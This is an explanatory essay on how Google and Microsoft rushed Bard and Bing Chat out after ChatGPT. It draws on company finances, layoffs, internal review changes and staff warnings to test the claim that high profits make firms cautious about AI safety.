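# Google's and Microsoft's hurried AI launches after ChatGPT, and whether high profits make companies cautious

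## The claim that profits buy caution, and how profitable Google and Microsoft were

In February 2023, Google and Microsoft announced their AI chatbots, Bard and Bing Chat, within a day of each other. OpenAI, a much smaller company, had released ChatGPT a little over two months earlier. Google and Microsoft were among the most profitable companies in the world. Each went ahead after its own reviewers, staff or partners warned that its product was not ready. The two launches bear on the common idea that a company with plenty of money will take its time over safety because it can afford to.

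### What the companies were launching

A large language model is trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage by repeatedly adding a likely next piece. ChatGPT and its rivals are chatbots, programs that people converse with, usually by typing, and they run on large language models. Turning a model that continues text into one that answers questions takes further training, which OpenAI (2022) described in the post that introduced ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained a model from its GPT-3.5 series to imitate these conversations. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message by quality. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores replies, and adjusted the chatbot over several rounds to produce replies with higher scores.

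Nothing in this procedure checks a reply against the facts. As a result, OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the launch, ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible answers that were wrong or nonsensical. The company said this was hard to fix, partly because the training had no source of truth and partly because a more cautious model would decline questions it could answer correctly. OpenAI also expected the chatbot to follow harmful instructions at times. VentureBeat reported that within hours a user had flagged its harmful response to a request for a story about the health benefits of crushed glass. An early assessment, *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, found that ChatGPT wrote with more finesse and coherence than earlier language models but still had their weaknesses.

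OpenAI put ChatGPT online on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, saying it wanted users' feedback. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it an early demo and "very much a research release". Users could reasonably expect less of a product described that way. A company that builds the same kind of system into a search engine promises more, because people use search engines to find correct answers.

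Large companies use internal launch reviews to check a product's risks before releasing it to the public. Reviewers record what could go wrong and advise the company to release the product, fix it or hold it back. Following that advice can require more spending on salaries and computing and, above all, more time, so a company's finances might affect whether the company follows it.

### The claim in its two forms

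The best-known statement of the claim comes from Peter Thiel, the investor and co-founder of PayPal, in *Zero to One*, a business book he wrote with his former student Blake Masters: "Monopolists can afford to think about things other than making money; non-monopolists can't." Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) reproduces the passage, in which Thiel compares Google with the restaurants of Mountain View, California, where Google has its headquarters. A restaurant there differs little from dozens of others. It charges low prices, pays minimum wage and employs the owner's relatives, and the owner can't focus on anything beyond the day's margins. In Thiel's account, Google doesn't have to worry about competitors, so it has more freedom to consider its workers, its products and its effect on the world. He sees the company's motto, "Don't be evil", as partly a branding ploy and partly the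 mark of a business successful enough to take ethics seriously without endangering itself.

Thiel was advising founders and arguing in favor of monopoly. He told Knowledge at Wharton in an interview that a founder should want the company always to be a monopoly. His passage on Google illustrates why that might be good for everyone else, but he doesn't compare how monopolies and competitive firms actually behave. A Slate Star Codex review raised two doubts. The first was that monopoly also removes the pressure to keep quality high. The second was that even Google could not rest for long, because Bing might overtake it or advertisers might find better places for their money. The review appeared four years before Microsoft relaunched Bing with a chatbot.

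Organisation theorists have a more exact term for what Thiel had in mind, organizational slack. Richard Cyert and James March defined it in 1963, in a passage that Suzuki quotes in a paper on slack and innovation, as the difference between the resources an organisation has and the payments it must make to hold together its coalition, the people whose cooperation keeps it going. A firm that takes in 100 and needs 80 to keep those people from leaving has slack of 20. Financial slack is the part of this that is money, which the company doesn't need to keep operating and could spend on testing or on waiting.

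How much surplus a company has depends heavily on who belongs to the coalition. Suzuki writes of a coalition of managers. If it also includes shareholders who will sell their shares or press for new management unless profits keep rising, then part of what looks like surplus in the accounts is needed to keep them satisfied. Managers of a company that is very rich by ordinary measures can therefore feel little freedom to spend.

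The claim that profits buy caution has a weak form and a strong form, which are easily confused. The weak form is that money makes caution possible, because a company with large profits can absorb a delay of some months that a company about to run out of cash could not. The strong form is that money is enough to produce caution, so a company with enough surplus will wait when its reviewers ask it to. Thiel's wording ("latitude", "can afford") commits him only to the weak form, although his choice of Google as the example suggests that he expected such a company to use the latitude.

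One well-documented case of a rich company overriding its reviewers is enough to refute the strong form as a general rule. It does not refute the weak form, because the company could still have waited. Google kept its own chatbots unreleased from 2020 to 2022, when it was just as rich, which is consistent with both forms. A third, statistical form of the claim is that richer companies are more careful on average, other things being equal. Researchers have examined this in other industries, but a handful of AI launches cannot settle it, since the companies differ in much besides money.

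### The version for AI developers

Writers on AI usually focus on how competition and thin margins make companies less cautious. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of research on risks from AI, applies a general finding from economics. Firms in highly competitive markets tend to under-invest in safety where fixed costs are high, each additional customer costs little to serve, and a product gains value as more people use it. The report gives the example of early commercial aviation, where aircraft were expensive to buy and maintain, margins were thin, and some airlines cut corners on safety procedures to keep fares competitive. An AI developer likewise spends heavily on training a model before the first customer pays. If rivals then force prices down, the developer has less to spend on everything else, and safety testing is an obvious thing to cut because it brings in no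 revenue of its own.

In March 2026, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reported that fierce competition had pushed AI developers to price aggressively and was squeezing their profits. By August, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026), OpenAI was cutting the price of one model by 80 percent, and Anthropic was selling a new model at half the price of its most capable one. Both were trying to keep customers who were moving to cheaper Chinese systems.

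Companies can be short of time as well as money. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, the policy writer Dean W. Ball argues that developers recover a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months after its release. Rivals then catch up and margins shrink, so every week of delay shortens the period in which the model can pay for itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about market share: a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Unlike the pressure of thin margins, this pressure also applies to rich companies, because a company with a hundred billion dollars in the bank can survive the loss of those customers but still loses them.

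Some have concluded that fewer developers would be safer. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) sets out the reasoning that competitive pressure may lead developers to skimp on safety research, so a monopoly held by a responsible developer would be preferable to breakneck competition because it would give society time to understand the technology and regulate it. This reasoning assumes the monopolist is responsible, which is what the strong form of the claim needs to prove. The paper also raises an opposing concern, that investments by Microsoft and Google in OpenAI and Anthropic might lead those smaller companies to give safety less priority.

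The evidence for the AI version of the claim is modest. The *International AI Safety Report* acknowledges that direct studies of safety spending in the AI market are lacking. It adds that firms sheltered from competition may also take excessive risks or cut corners, though the evidence for this effect is mixed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a mathematical analysis, reaches a contrary result. It considers a provider that sells other firms access to a language model. Those firms bear safety-related costs, so they will pay more for a safer model, and the provider invests in safety in order to charge them more. Competition among the firms generally raises that investment. Because these firms are the provider's customers, the result does not directly address the worry about developers racing one another. It does bear on the slack claim, since the provider invests to earn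 a higher fee and not because it has money to spare.

### The accounts

By any ordinary measure, Google and Microsoft were far more profitable than Thiel's restaurants. The figures below come from the 2022 annual report of Alphabet, Google's parent company, from Microsoft's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) and, for Microsoft's cash, from its *Earnings Release FY23 Q4* (2023). Operating margin is the share of revenue left after running costs, before interest and tax. Microsoft's fiscal year ends on 30 June, so the launch of Bing Chat fell in fiscal 2023.

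| | Alphabet, 2022 | Microsoft, fiscal 2022 | Microsoft, fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $282.8 billion | $198.3 billion | $211.9 billion |
| Operating income | $74.8 billion | $83.4 billion | $88.5 billion |
| Operating margin | 26% | 42% | 42% |
| Cash and short-term investments at year-end | $113.8 billion | $104.8 billion | $111.3 billion |

Alphabet's running costs in 2022 were about $208 billion. If every customer had stopped paying on 1 January 2023, its cash and short-term securities would have covered those costs for around six and a half months. Microsoft's reserves of June 2022 would have lasted nearly eleven months at that year's rate of spending. Neither company faced such a loss of revenue. Releasing a chatbot later would have left their existing sales untouched at first, and the danger was that customers might drift to a rival in the meantime.

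That danger was larger for Google because the profits that could have let it move more slowly came largely from search advertising, which a question-answering chatbot might replace. In 2022, the line that Alphabet labels "Google Search & other" brought in $162.5 billion, or 57 percent of all revenue. Google Services, the division that contains search, YouTube and the Android app store, earned $86.6 billion in operating income. This was more than Alphabet earned as a whole, since the cloud business and the experimental ventures lost money.

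The companies' profit trends also differed. Alphabet's operating income fell by 5 percent in 2022, its margin dropped from 31 to 26 percent, and its net income fell by 21 percent, to $60.0 billion. Microsoft's margin held steady, partly because of an accounting change. In July 2022 the company lengthened the assumed working life of its servers from four years to six, which added $3.7 billion to operating income in fiscal 2023. Without the change, the margin would have been about 40 percent.

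Alphabet's operations generated $91.5 billion in cash in 2022, and the company spent $31.5 billion of that on data centres, equipment and buildings. That left about $60 billion, which was slack by the accounting definition. Alphabet used $59.3 billion to buy back its own shares. No creditor or supplier had required the buybacks, and the board could have made them smaller.

### The layoffs of January 2023

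Both companies announced large job cuts just before they announced their chatbots. On 18 January, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2023), told employees in *Focusing on our short- and long-term opportunity* that the company would cut 10,000 jobs, a little under 5 percent of its workforce. Microsoft took a $1.2 billion charge, including $800 million for severance. In the same memo, Nadella described a major new wave of computing built on AI and an industry "unforgiving to anyone who doesn't adapt to platform shifts". He promised to keep hiring in strategic areas.

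Two days later, Alphabet announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, some 6 percent of its staff. In the e-mail announcing the cuts, *A difficult decision to set us up for the future*, chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote that the company had hired for a different economic reality and now had to "reengineer our cost base". He linked the savings to AI: "Being constrained in some areas allows us to bet big on others."

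In November 2022, two months before Alphabet announced 12,000 job cuts, the London hedge fund TCI wrote to Pichai that the company had too many employees and paid them too much, Bloomberg reported. TCI also asked him to set a public target for profit margins. According to SiliconANGLE's *Activist investor TCI urges Alphabet to reduce costs* (2022), the fund put the operating margin of Google Services at 39 percent in 2021 and thought 40 percent "should be easily achievable". Taylor (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s old hedge fund boss*, describes a second letter, dated the day the cuts were announced, in which TCI's founder Christopher Hohn called for Alphabet to reduce its workforce by about 20 percent, to roughly 150,000 people. TCI, with a $6 billion stake, was only one shareholder among many, but Love, Alba and Bergen (2023), in *Google parent Alphabet is slashing 12,000 jobs*, also reported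 that the cuts followed investor pressure to curb spending.

The layoffs are only suggestive evidence that the companies' managers did not think they had money to spare. While both companies were preparing their answers to ChatGPT, their chief executives were telling staff that money was tight in most areas but available for AI. At least one investor in one of the companies thought the same of that company. But the layoffs did not make either company poorer, since lower payrolls raise later profits, and the hiring that came before could explain them. By Hohn's count, Alphabet had taken on more than 30,000 people in the first nine months of 2022.

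### Signs of a rushed launch

A company can launch quickly without being reckless if its product is ready. Five signs help distinguish a rushed launch from a merely fast one.

1. The company skipped a launch review, or a manager overruled its result.
2. The company knew of serious defects when it launched. General fallibility is not enough, since every chatbot of this kind sometimes states falsehoods and OpenAI published a list of ChatGPT's failings on its first day. The defect has to be one that staff, partners or test users had reported and that a reasonable reviewer would have wanted repaired first.
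3. The company cut testing short, measured against its own plans or its usual practice.
4. The company reduced the staff responsible for safety in the months around the launch.
5. The company made emergency repairs afterwards, such as sudden limits on use or the withdrawal of a feature.

Emergency repairs are the weakest of these signs. Some companies limit a release by waiting list, country, age or number of messages so that faults appear while few people are using the product, and a quick repair may then mean the plan is working. An overruled review or a shortened test is stronger evidence, because it shows what managers decided before they knew how the public would react. Outsiders usually learn of such decisions from leaked documents and from employees who talk to reporters, so the strongest evidence is often second-hand, and the company can dispute it.

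## Google holds back its chatbots, 2020 to 2022

Google had a working chatbot in January 2020, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a far larger one the following year. It released neither to the general public. Google was already very rich, so wealth alone cannot explain why it later moved so fast. The main difference was that no rival had yet released a comparable product.

### Meena and LaMDA

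The 2020 chatbot was called Meena. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) described it on Google's research blog, in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, as a step towards a program that could talk about almost any subject. Most chatbots at the time could handle only the tasks their makers had planned for. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, and learned from 40 billion words of public social media conversations.

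In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) measured Meena's quality against that of other chatbots. They collected about 100 free-form conversations with each chatbot and asked judges whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit dozens of other remarks. A chatbot's score is the average of its percentages of sensible and specific replies. People talking to one another scored 86 percent. The full version of Meena scored 79 percent, 23 points above the existing chatbots in the comparison.

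Judges were supposed to mark factual errors as not making sense, but nobody scored Meena's replies for abuse or bias. Adiwardana and Luong said Google was not offering a public demonstration because of safety and bias, but might share the trained model with researchers in the coming months. Three people with knowledge of the process later told the New York Times that Google had judged Meena too risky to release (*In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, reprinted by Communications Today).

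Google announced Meena's successor, LaMDA, in 2021. Its largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, and Google trained it on nearly 40 times as many words. The paper *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model produced an answer. It wrote several candidate replies, and a filter trained on examples labelled by paid workers removed the ones it rated unsafe. The system could then check claims against an outside source, such as a search engine, and it ranked the remaining candidates by quality.

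The researchers also took the replies that made a claim about the outside world and measured the percentage that an authoritative source could support, which they called groundedness. Making the model larger improved its conversation, but its safety and groundedness remained far below human level. Further training on the workers' labels improved both considerably, though LaMDA was still below human level on each. Google's executives therefore had written evidence of the defects they later cited, although the paper does not specify how close to human level a chatbot must be before a company can release it.

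### Who wanted a release

Two of LaMDA's creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, thought it was ready for use outside Google. Mogg's *Google missed big chance with ChatGPT-like tech, report claims* summarises a Wall Street Journal account of the dispute, which relied on people familiar with it. The pair told colleagues that their work could change how people searched the web and used computers. They asked Google to offer a public demonstration and to build the chatbot into Google Assistant, its voice helper. Executives refused, saying the technology fell short of the company's standards for AI safety and fairness. Both men left Google in 2021.

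Google did let some outsiders try its AI. In May 2022 it presented AI Test Kitchen, a limited public trial of LaMDA, at its annual developer conference. It also had the novelist Robin Sloan test an experimental writing tool, which he didn't find very useful. Fortune (2023) observed that another company might have released the tool anyway, as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT, while Google was more selective about who could try its AI.

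Hardly anyone outside Google could use LaMDA, but it became famous in June 2022 when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed that it was sentient, meaning that it had experiences of its own. Google fired him in July, according to TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times*. The publicity was awkward for Google, and Pichai was still answering questions about the claim in September, when he told a conference that LaMDA was "not sentient by any stretch of the imagination", Fortune (2022) reported.

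### The staff meeting of December 2022

About a week after ChatGPT appeared, Google held an all-staff meeting. One of the most popular questions from employees was whether the company had missed an opportunity, given that it had had LaMDA for some time. CNBC obtained an account of the answers, which Newsio (2022) republished.

Pichai and Jeff Dean, the long-time head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had similar technology but that a mistake would do it more harm, because people have to be able to trust what Google tells them. Dean said the company faced much more "reputational risk" than a small startup, so it was moving more conservatively. He said factual accuracy mattered greatly for search-like uses, while bias, toxicity and safety mattered for others. When a model lacked a reliable answer, he said, it might make one up, such as that elephants lay the largest eggs of any animal.

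OpenAI was in an easier position. Altman wrote on Twitter that weekend that it was a mistake to rely on ChatGPT for anything important. Google could hardly attach that warning to a search engine with billions of users.

Neither man argued for holding back indefinitely. Dean said Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products", and Pichai promised a lot for 2023. Employees were also thinking about money. Pichai read out a question about headlines claiming that Google search was dying. Search revenue had grown only 4 percent in a year.

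### Harm, reputation or search revenue

Google has always said it held back its chatbots out of concern about harm. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge of search, testified to this in October 2023, when the US Department of Justice was suing the company for illegally maintaining a monopoly. He said Google had thought it "not quite yet responsible" to put the technology in front of users because of worries about factual accuracy and toxicity. Alba and Nylen (2023), in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*, report the department's opposing theory that Google was well ahead and delayed its chatbots for fear of losing its monopoly in search.

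The department needed to show that consumers had suffered, and a deliberate delay of better technology would have helped it do so. Google needed an innocent reason for the delay. But Google's researchers had already cited safety and bias in the Meena post of January 2020, months before the department filed its case and long before anyone was asking why Google lagged behind OpenAI, so Google's lawyers probably did not invent the explanation for the trial.

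Fear for the brand is hard to separate from concern about harm, since a chatbot that insults people hurts both them and the brand. The two motives differ over harms that nobody would notice or trace to the company, which matter only to a company that cares about harm itself. Dean's answer to the staff mentioned both motives. An earlier episode suggests that Google gave visible embarrassment a lot of weight. In 2015 its photo service tagged pictures of a Black programmer and a friend as gorillas. In 2018 Google acknowledged that it had never repaired the recognition system and had simply blocked results for "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey", according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation.

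The remaining explanation is that chatbots could reduce Google's advertising revenue. Google earns money when people click paid links, and someone who has just read a complete answer has less reason to click. Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times in December 2022 that advertising had brought in more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in 2021. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee whose startup was developing a similar product, told them that Google had "a business model issue".

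The economist Kenneth Arrow described the general problem in 1962, and economists now call it the replacement effect. Suppose an established seller earns a profit P from its current product, and a new product would earn N and make the old one obsolete. A newcomer that launches the new product gains N, but the established seller gains only N − P because it loses its old profit. If P is 100, N is 120 and development costs 50, the newcomer makes 70 and the established seller loses 30. The established seller therefore won't launch the better product, however much cash it has. The calculation assumes that nobody else launches the product, since a rival's launch would destroy the old profit anyway.

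Google's position may have been worse than in this example, because a chatbot could earn less than the search pages it displaced. As a hypothetical illustration, if chatbot answers had replaced a tenth of Google's searches in 2022 and earned half as much per search, the company would have lost about $8 billion of its $162.5 billion in search revenue. In *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said Google had delayed because it was unwilling to undermine its existing revenue, and denied that it had been cautious. He knew the company from the inside but was running a competitor by then.

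Some of what Google withheld fits this explanation poorly. A writing tool for novelists takes no clicks from search ads, and a small demo of Meena would have taken very few. Google's refusal to put LaMDA into Google Assistant is less clear, since people might have asked the assistant things they would otherwise have searched for. As all three explanations predict, Google was already using language models behind the scenes to interpret search queries, where they could neither insult a user nor replace a paid link.

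The risk of losing advertising revenue was therefore probably one reason Google kept chatbots away from search, but it does not explain all of the company's restraint, and concern for its reputation explains more of the cases. Either motive changes what the period shows about the idea that profits let companies be cautious. Google had a trusted name and a very profitable search engine to protect, and until late 2022 waiting protected both with little apparent downside. A company with as much to lose but much less cash might also have waited.

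### How Google treated its internal critics

Google's treatment of its AI ethics researchers suggests that concern about harm was not its main motive for holding back its chatbots. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the company's AI ethics team. In late 2020, Google blocked them from publishing a paper warning that large language models could produce abusive and discriminatory language. Google pushed out Gebru that December and Mitchell in February 2021. The immediate disputes were about other things. Gebru had criticised the company's diversity efforts, and Google accused Mitchell of breaking its code of conduct by copying work e-mails to a personal account. Mitchell told the New York Times that she had been trying to help Google release products responsibly.

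Google then reorganised the work under a new head, Marian Croak, who promised to double the size of the ethics team. Some employees noticed little improvement. One told Bloomberg that managers routinely discouraged them from working on fairness because it got in the way of their "real work", and that this affected their performance review.

Google also had a dispute with El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a university professor who worked there part-time. According to Communications Today, Google refused in January 2022 to let him publish a paper that used mathematical theorems to argue that the largest models are more vulnerable to attack and carry unusual privacy risks. Reviewers asked for substantial changes, and he released the paper through the École Polytechnique instead. In Insurance Journal's milder account, El Mhamdi dates a paper on much the same subject to late 2022 and says he offered to drop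 his Google affiliation after the company questioned his using it. The two reports may concern different papers. He left Google in early 2023, complaining of "research censorship".

Two employees told Bloomberg in 2023 that ethics reviews of Google's products were still almost entirely voluntary. Google required reviews for research papers, for its cloud division's deals and products, and for sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. A critical paper was therefore certain to be reviewed, but a consumer product might not be. A company worried about its reputation could be expected to act this way, since a damaging paper and an offensive chatbot both make bad headlines. The executives who held back Meena and LaMDA may still have cared about harm, but the policy suggests that Google's restraint depended on their judgement at the time, with few binding rules to hold them to it if their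 priorities changed.

### What Google's leaders later thought of the delay

Pichai has defended the decision. In October 2025 he gave OpenAI credit for launching first and said that Google would probably have released its own chatbot a few months later. He said that when ChatGPT launched, Google's version "still had a lot of issues" and releasing it would have carried a lot of risk, NDTV reported. On the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026, he said that Google had conceived the same product as ChatGPT in LaMDA, but that the internal version he saw was "a lot more toxic". He added that years of measuring search quality had perhaps given the company a higher standard for release, according to PPC Land.

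Pichai has also played down the worry about advertising. In an interview, David Friedberg asked him about the innovator's dilemma, the idea that successful companies miss new technologies because adopting them would hurt their existing business (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). Pichai answered that "the dilemma only exists if you treat it as a dilemma" and said that searches with AI-written summaries now earned as much from advertising as searches without them. If so, the feared loss did not occur for that product, but Google's managers could not have known this in 2021.

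Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, is more critical. "We for sure messed up," he told an audience at Stanford University in *Google Origins and AI Futures* (Brin, 2025). Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, eight years earlier. Brin thinks the company then failed to take it seriously enough or to invest enough in the computing power to scale it up. He said Google was also "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". But he does not think Google should always have launched sooner. Asked about past mistakes in the same talk, he named Google Glass, the company's computerised spectacles, which he had tried to sell before they were cheap or polished enough.

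Brin's first complaint is that Google spent too little, which is different from being too careful. Part of the delay that looked like caution from outside may have happened because Google had plenty of money but had not yet decided that chatbots were worth much of it.

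## Google's code red and the launch of Bard

Google stopped holding back its chatbots within weeks of ChatGPT's release. It moved staff onto AI products in December 2022, announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023 and began admitting the public from a waiting list on 21 March. It dropped the waiting list in May.

Most of what outsiders know about the decisions behind Bard comes from two investigations published in April 2023. Bloomberg relied on 18 current and former Google workers and on internal documents, in a report reprinted by Insurance Journal. The New York Times relied on 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft and on documents from both companies, in a report reprinted by Communications Today. Many of the sources were anonymous, and some may have spoken to both outlets, so the two reports may not be fully independent. The screenshots and the recording that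 reporters examined are better evidence than their sources' recollections.

### The emergency of December 2022

Grant and Metz, who had obtained a memo and an audio recording, reported in December that ChatGPT had led Google's management to declare a "code red", and that one executive thought the company's future depended on its response. Pichai was taking part in meetings on AI strategy and had upended the work of many groups. Google reassigned employees from research, Trust and Safety (the department that deals with abuse of its products) and other departments to help develop and release new AI products until the developer conference in May.

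Pichai also called in Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, who had given up their daily roles in 2019. According to a January 2023 New York Times report, reprinted by Deccan Herald, they met with executives several times in December, reviewed the AI strategy, approved plans and suggested ways to add more chatbot features to the search engine. The reporters also saw slides outlining Google's plans to unveil more than 20 new products during 2023 and demonstrate a version of search with a chatbot. The products included an image generator, tools that write computer code, a wallpaper maker for Google's phones and an application for viewing shoes in three dimensions. The emergency had become a general push to release AI products, few of which would have competed directly with ChatGPT.

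Pichai later objected to the name. "I did not issue a code red," he said, laughing, on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork on 31 March 2023, in the episode *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), though he allowed that other people had probably sent e-mails saying there was one. He confirmed that he had asked teams to move with urgency and had called the founders, and said Brin had been spending time with the engineers. His denial is about who used the phrase and does not contradict the reported changes. Casey Newton, one of the hosts, said he understood that promotions and bonuses for many employees now depended on reaching some goal related to AI, but he did not name a source. If he was right, many people building these products had a personal reason to want the reviews over quickly.

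### How the launch review changed

A panel of executives called the Advanced Technology Review Council examined Google's most sensitive AI plans. Its members included Jeff Dean and Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer. The council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared and reviewed the products Google planned to show in May.

At a council meeting after ChatGPT's release, perhaps the same one, Walker told research and safety executives that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI. The account comes from Jen Gennai, who attended the meeting and directed the Responsible Innovation group, whose job was to uphold Google's published AI principles. The New York Times reviewed a recording in which she described the meeting to her staff. In her retelling, Walker told the executives, "This is the company priority", and then, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." He told them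 to fast-track AI projects, and some replied that they would maintain safety standards.

Gennai was paraphrasing, and Walker did invite objections. But he told the council what the company wanted before he asked for objections, which left members more room to discuss how to release the products than whether to release them. Gennai's team had already documented its concerns that chatbots could produce false information, harm users who became emotionally attached to them, and help people harass others online on a large scale.

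Google set two standards in the slides that Deccan Herald describes. For the planned demonstration of search with a chatbot, it prioritized getting facts right, ensuring safety and getting rid of misinformation. The standard for other products was lower, and Google would try to curb hate, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them. It might, for example, block certain words to avoid hate speech. Bard presumably fell under the lower standard, because Google released it as a separate product alongside search. Google kept its strictest requirements for search, which earned most of its money and which people relied on for facts.

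According to The New York Times, the presentation also described a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. Google would look for ways to let the teams building AI conduct their own reviews, and would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". When the hosts of Hard Fork asked about the Green Lane, Pichai said that bottlenecks form when many parts of a big company move at once, that Google was only trying to be efficient, and that its commitment to privacy and safety work was unwavering. Efficiency could explain faster reviews, which need not be less thorough, but it does not explain a change in how much risk Google would accept.

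Google scores its products in several categories to measure whether they are ready for the public. At a meeting of her group in December, Gennai suggested that releasing products faster might require compromises in categories other than child safety, where engineers still had to reach 100 percent. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she said a product might not have to reach 99 percent: "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something".

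Bloomberg did not explain how Google calculates the scores, so a fairness score of 85 percent does not necessarily mean that 15 percent of answers are biased. It also did not report Bard's scores or whether Gennai's suggestion became a rule. The faults that employees later found in Bard were mostly false and dangerous answers, which a lower standard for fairness would not explain. Still, three months before the reviewers evaluated Bard, Gennai, who led their group, cited speed as the reason to accept lower standards than they were used to.

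Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided to call the new products "experiments" because they thought the public might then forgive the products' shortcomings. The staff responsible for safety and ethics had been told not to get in the way of the generative AI tools or try to kill them.

### The telescope advertisement

Bard made its first public mistake before anyone outside Google could use it. Pichai (2023) announced the chatbot in *An important next step on our AI journey* on 6 February, the day before Microsoft presented its own. He said Google was opening Bard to "trusted testers" and would make it more widely available in the coming weeks. The post included a short animation in which a user asks Bard which discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. One of Bard's suggestions was the false claim that the telescope had taken the very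 first pictures of a planet outside the solar system.

The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken the first such picture in 2004. Reuters pointed out the error on 8 February, shortly before Google held an event in Paris about AI in search. By the time Coulter and Bensinger described the mistake in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, the advertisement had more than a million views on Twitter. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value that day, much more than its profit for all of 2022.

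A Google spokesperson replied that the telescope mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, "something that we're kicking off this week" with the trusted testers. Google had therefore advertised Bard with sample answers before outside testing had properly begun. *Can ChatGPT-like Generative Models Guarantee Factual Accuracy?* (2023) examined another doubtful answer, from a video demonstration in which Bard explained when various constellations are visible. Bard's dates for Orion conflicted with other sources, and the top Google search result gave January to March as the best time to see it.

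Neither mistake could have hurt anyone, but Google had chosen these answers itself and could have checked either one with a single search. Two months earlier, Dean had told employees that factual accuracy was very important for anything like search.

### What investors were punishing

Newspapers usually blame the fall in Alphabet's shares on Bard's error about the James Webb Space Telescope. If they are right, investors were punishing Google for carelessness, which gave it a reason to be more careful. But investors may instead have been punishing it for being behind Microsoft, which would have been a reason to hurry.

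On 8 February, the day the error was reported, Google gave no details at the event in Paris of how or when it would build Bard into its main search engine. Microsoft had said the day before that its new Bing was already available. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that Google had "fallen asleep" on bringing AI into search, and that its scramble to catch up had produced a rushed announcement with a wrong answer in it. Gulf Business (2023) quoted Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who thought that ChatGPT and the Bing announcement had created a narrative that Google's search business was under threat.

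The timing partly supports each explanation. Investors had known about the new Bing since Tuesday, and Alphabet's shares closed that day still up about 15 percent for the year. They fell by as much as 9 percent on Wednesday, so something that happened that day must have mattered. But the shares dropped by up to another 5.1 percent on Thursday, and BNN Bloomberg (2023) put the total loss at about $170 billion. Alphabet's disappointing earnings report shortly before had lowered the shares by only 2.8 percent. Investors can hardly have cared more about a factual error in an advertisement for a free, unreleased product than about a quarter's earnings. They more likely took the error as evidence that Google's technology was behind.

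Investors' behavior in May fits this reading. Google presented new AI tools at its developer conference on 10 May, and Fortune (2023) reported that its shares rose 12 percent within about a week, adding $160 billion to the company's value. Investors may have thought the products had improved since February, so the rise does not prove that they cared only about speed. Still, the two episodes gave Google's managers a reason to check their advertisements but not to postpone a product.

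Neither movement in the share price changed how much cash Alphabet held, so the company could have paid for a longer test in March as easily as in January. But the fall in February made it more damaging for Google to appear late. Besides investors, Google had to worry about Samsung, which by April was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing as the search engine on its devices.

### Staff warnings and the changed evaluation

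Google's employees had stronger objections to Bard than its error about the telescope. In February one of them wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong even on simple factual questions.

Shortly before Bard's public release in March, Google asked employees to try it. Bloomberg saw screenshots of their discussion. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy". One employee said that when asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. Another wrote that its answers about scuba diving would probably result in serious injury or death.

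These are individual reactions, and nobody reported how often Bard gave dangerous advice or whether ChatGPT did better on the same questions. SiliconANGLE's *Google employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite ethical flaws* (2023) considered it a little unfair to criticize only Google, since OpenAI's and Microsoft's chatbots could also state falsehoods confidently. This is a fair defense against the charge that Bard was unusually bad, but a weaker defense of the decision to release it, because Google's own staff had already described specific answers that could get someone killed.

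Two reviewers in Gennai's group reached a similar conclusion in a formal risk evaluation submitted in March, and recommended that Google block Bard's imminent release. They knew about the safeguards but still thought the chatbot was not ready. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai then edited the document to remove the recommendation and play down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources described this as overruling the evaluation.

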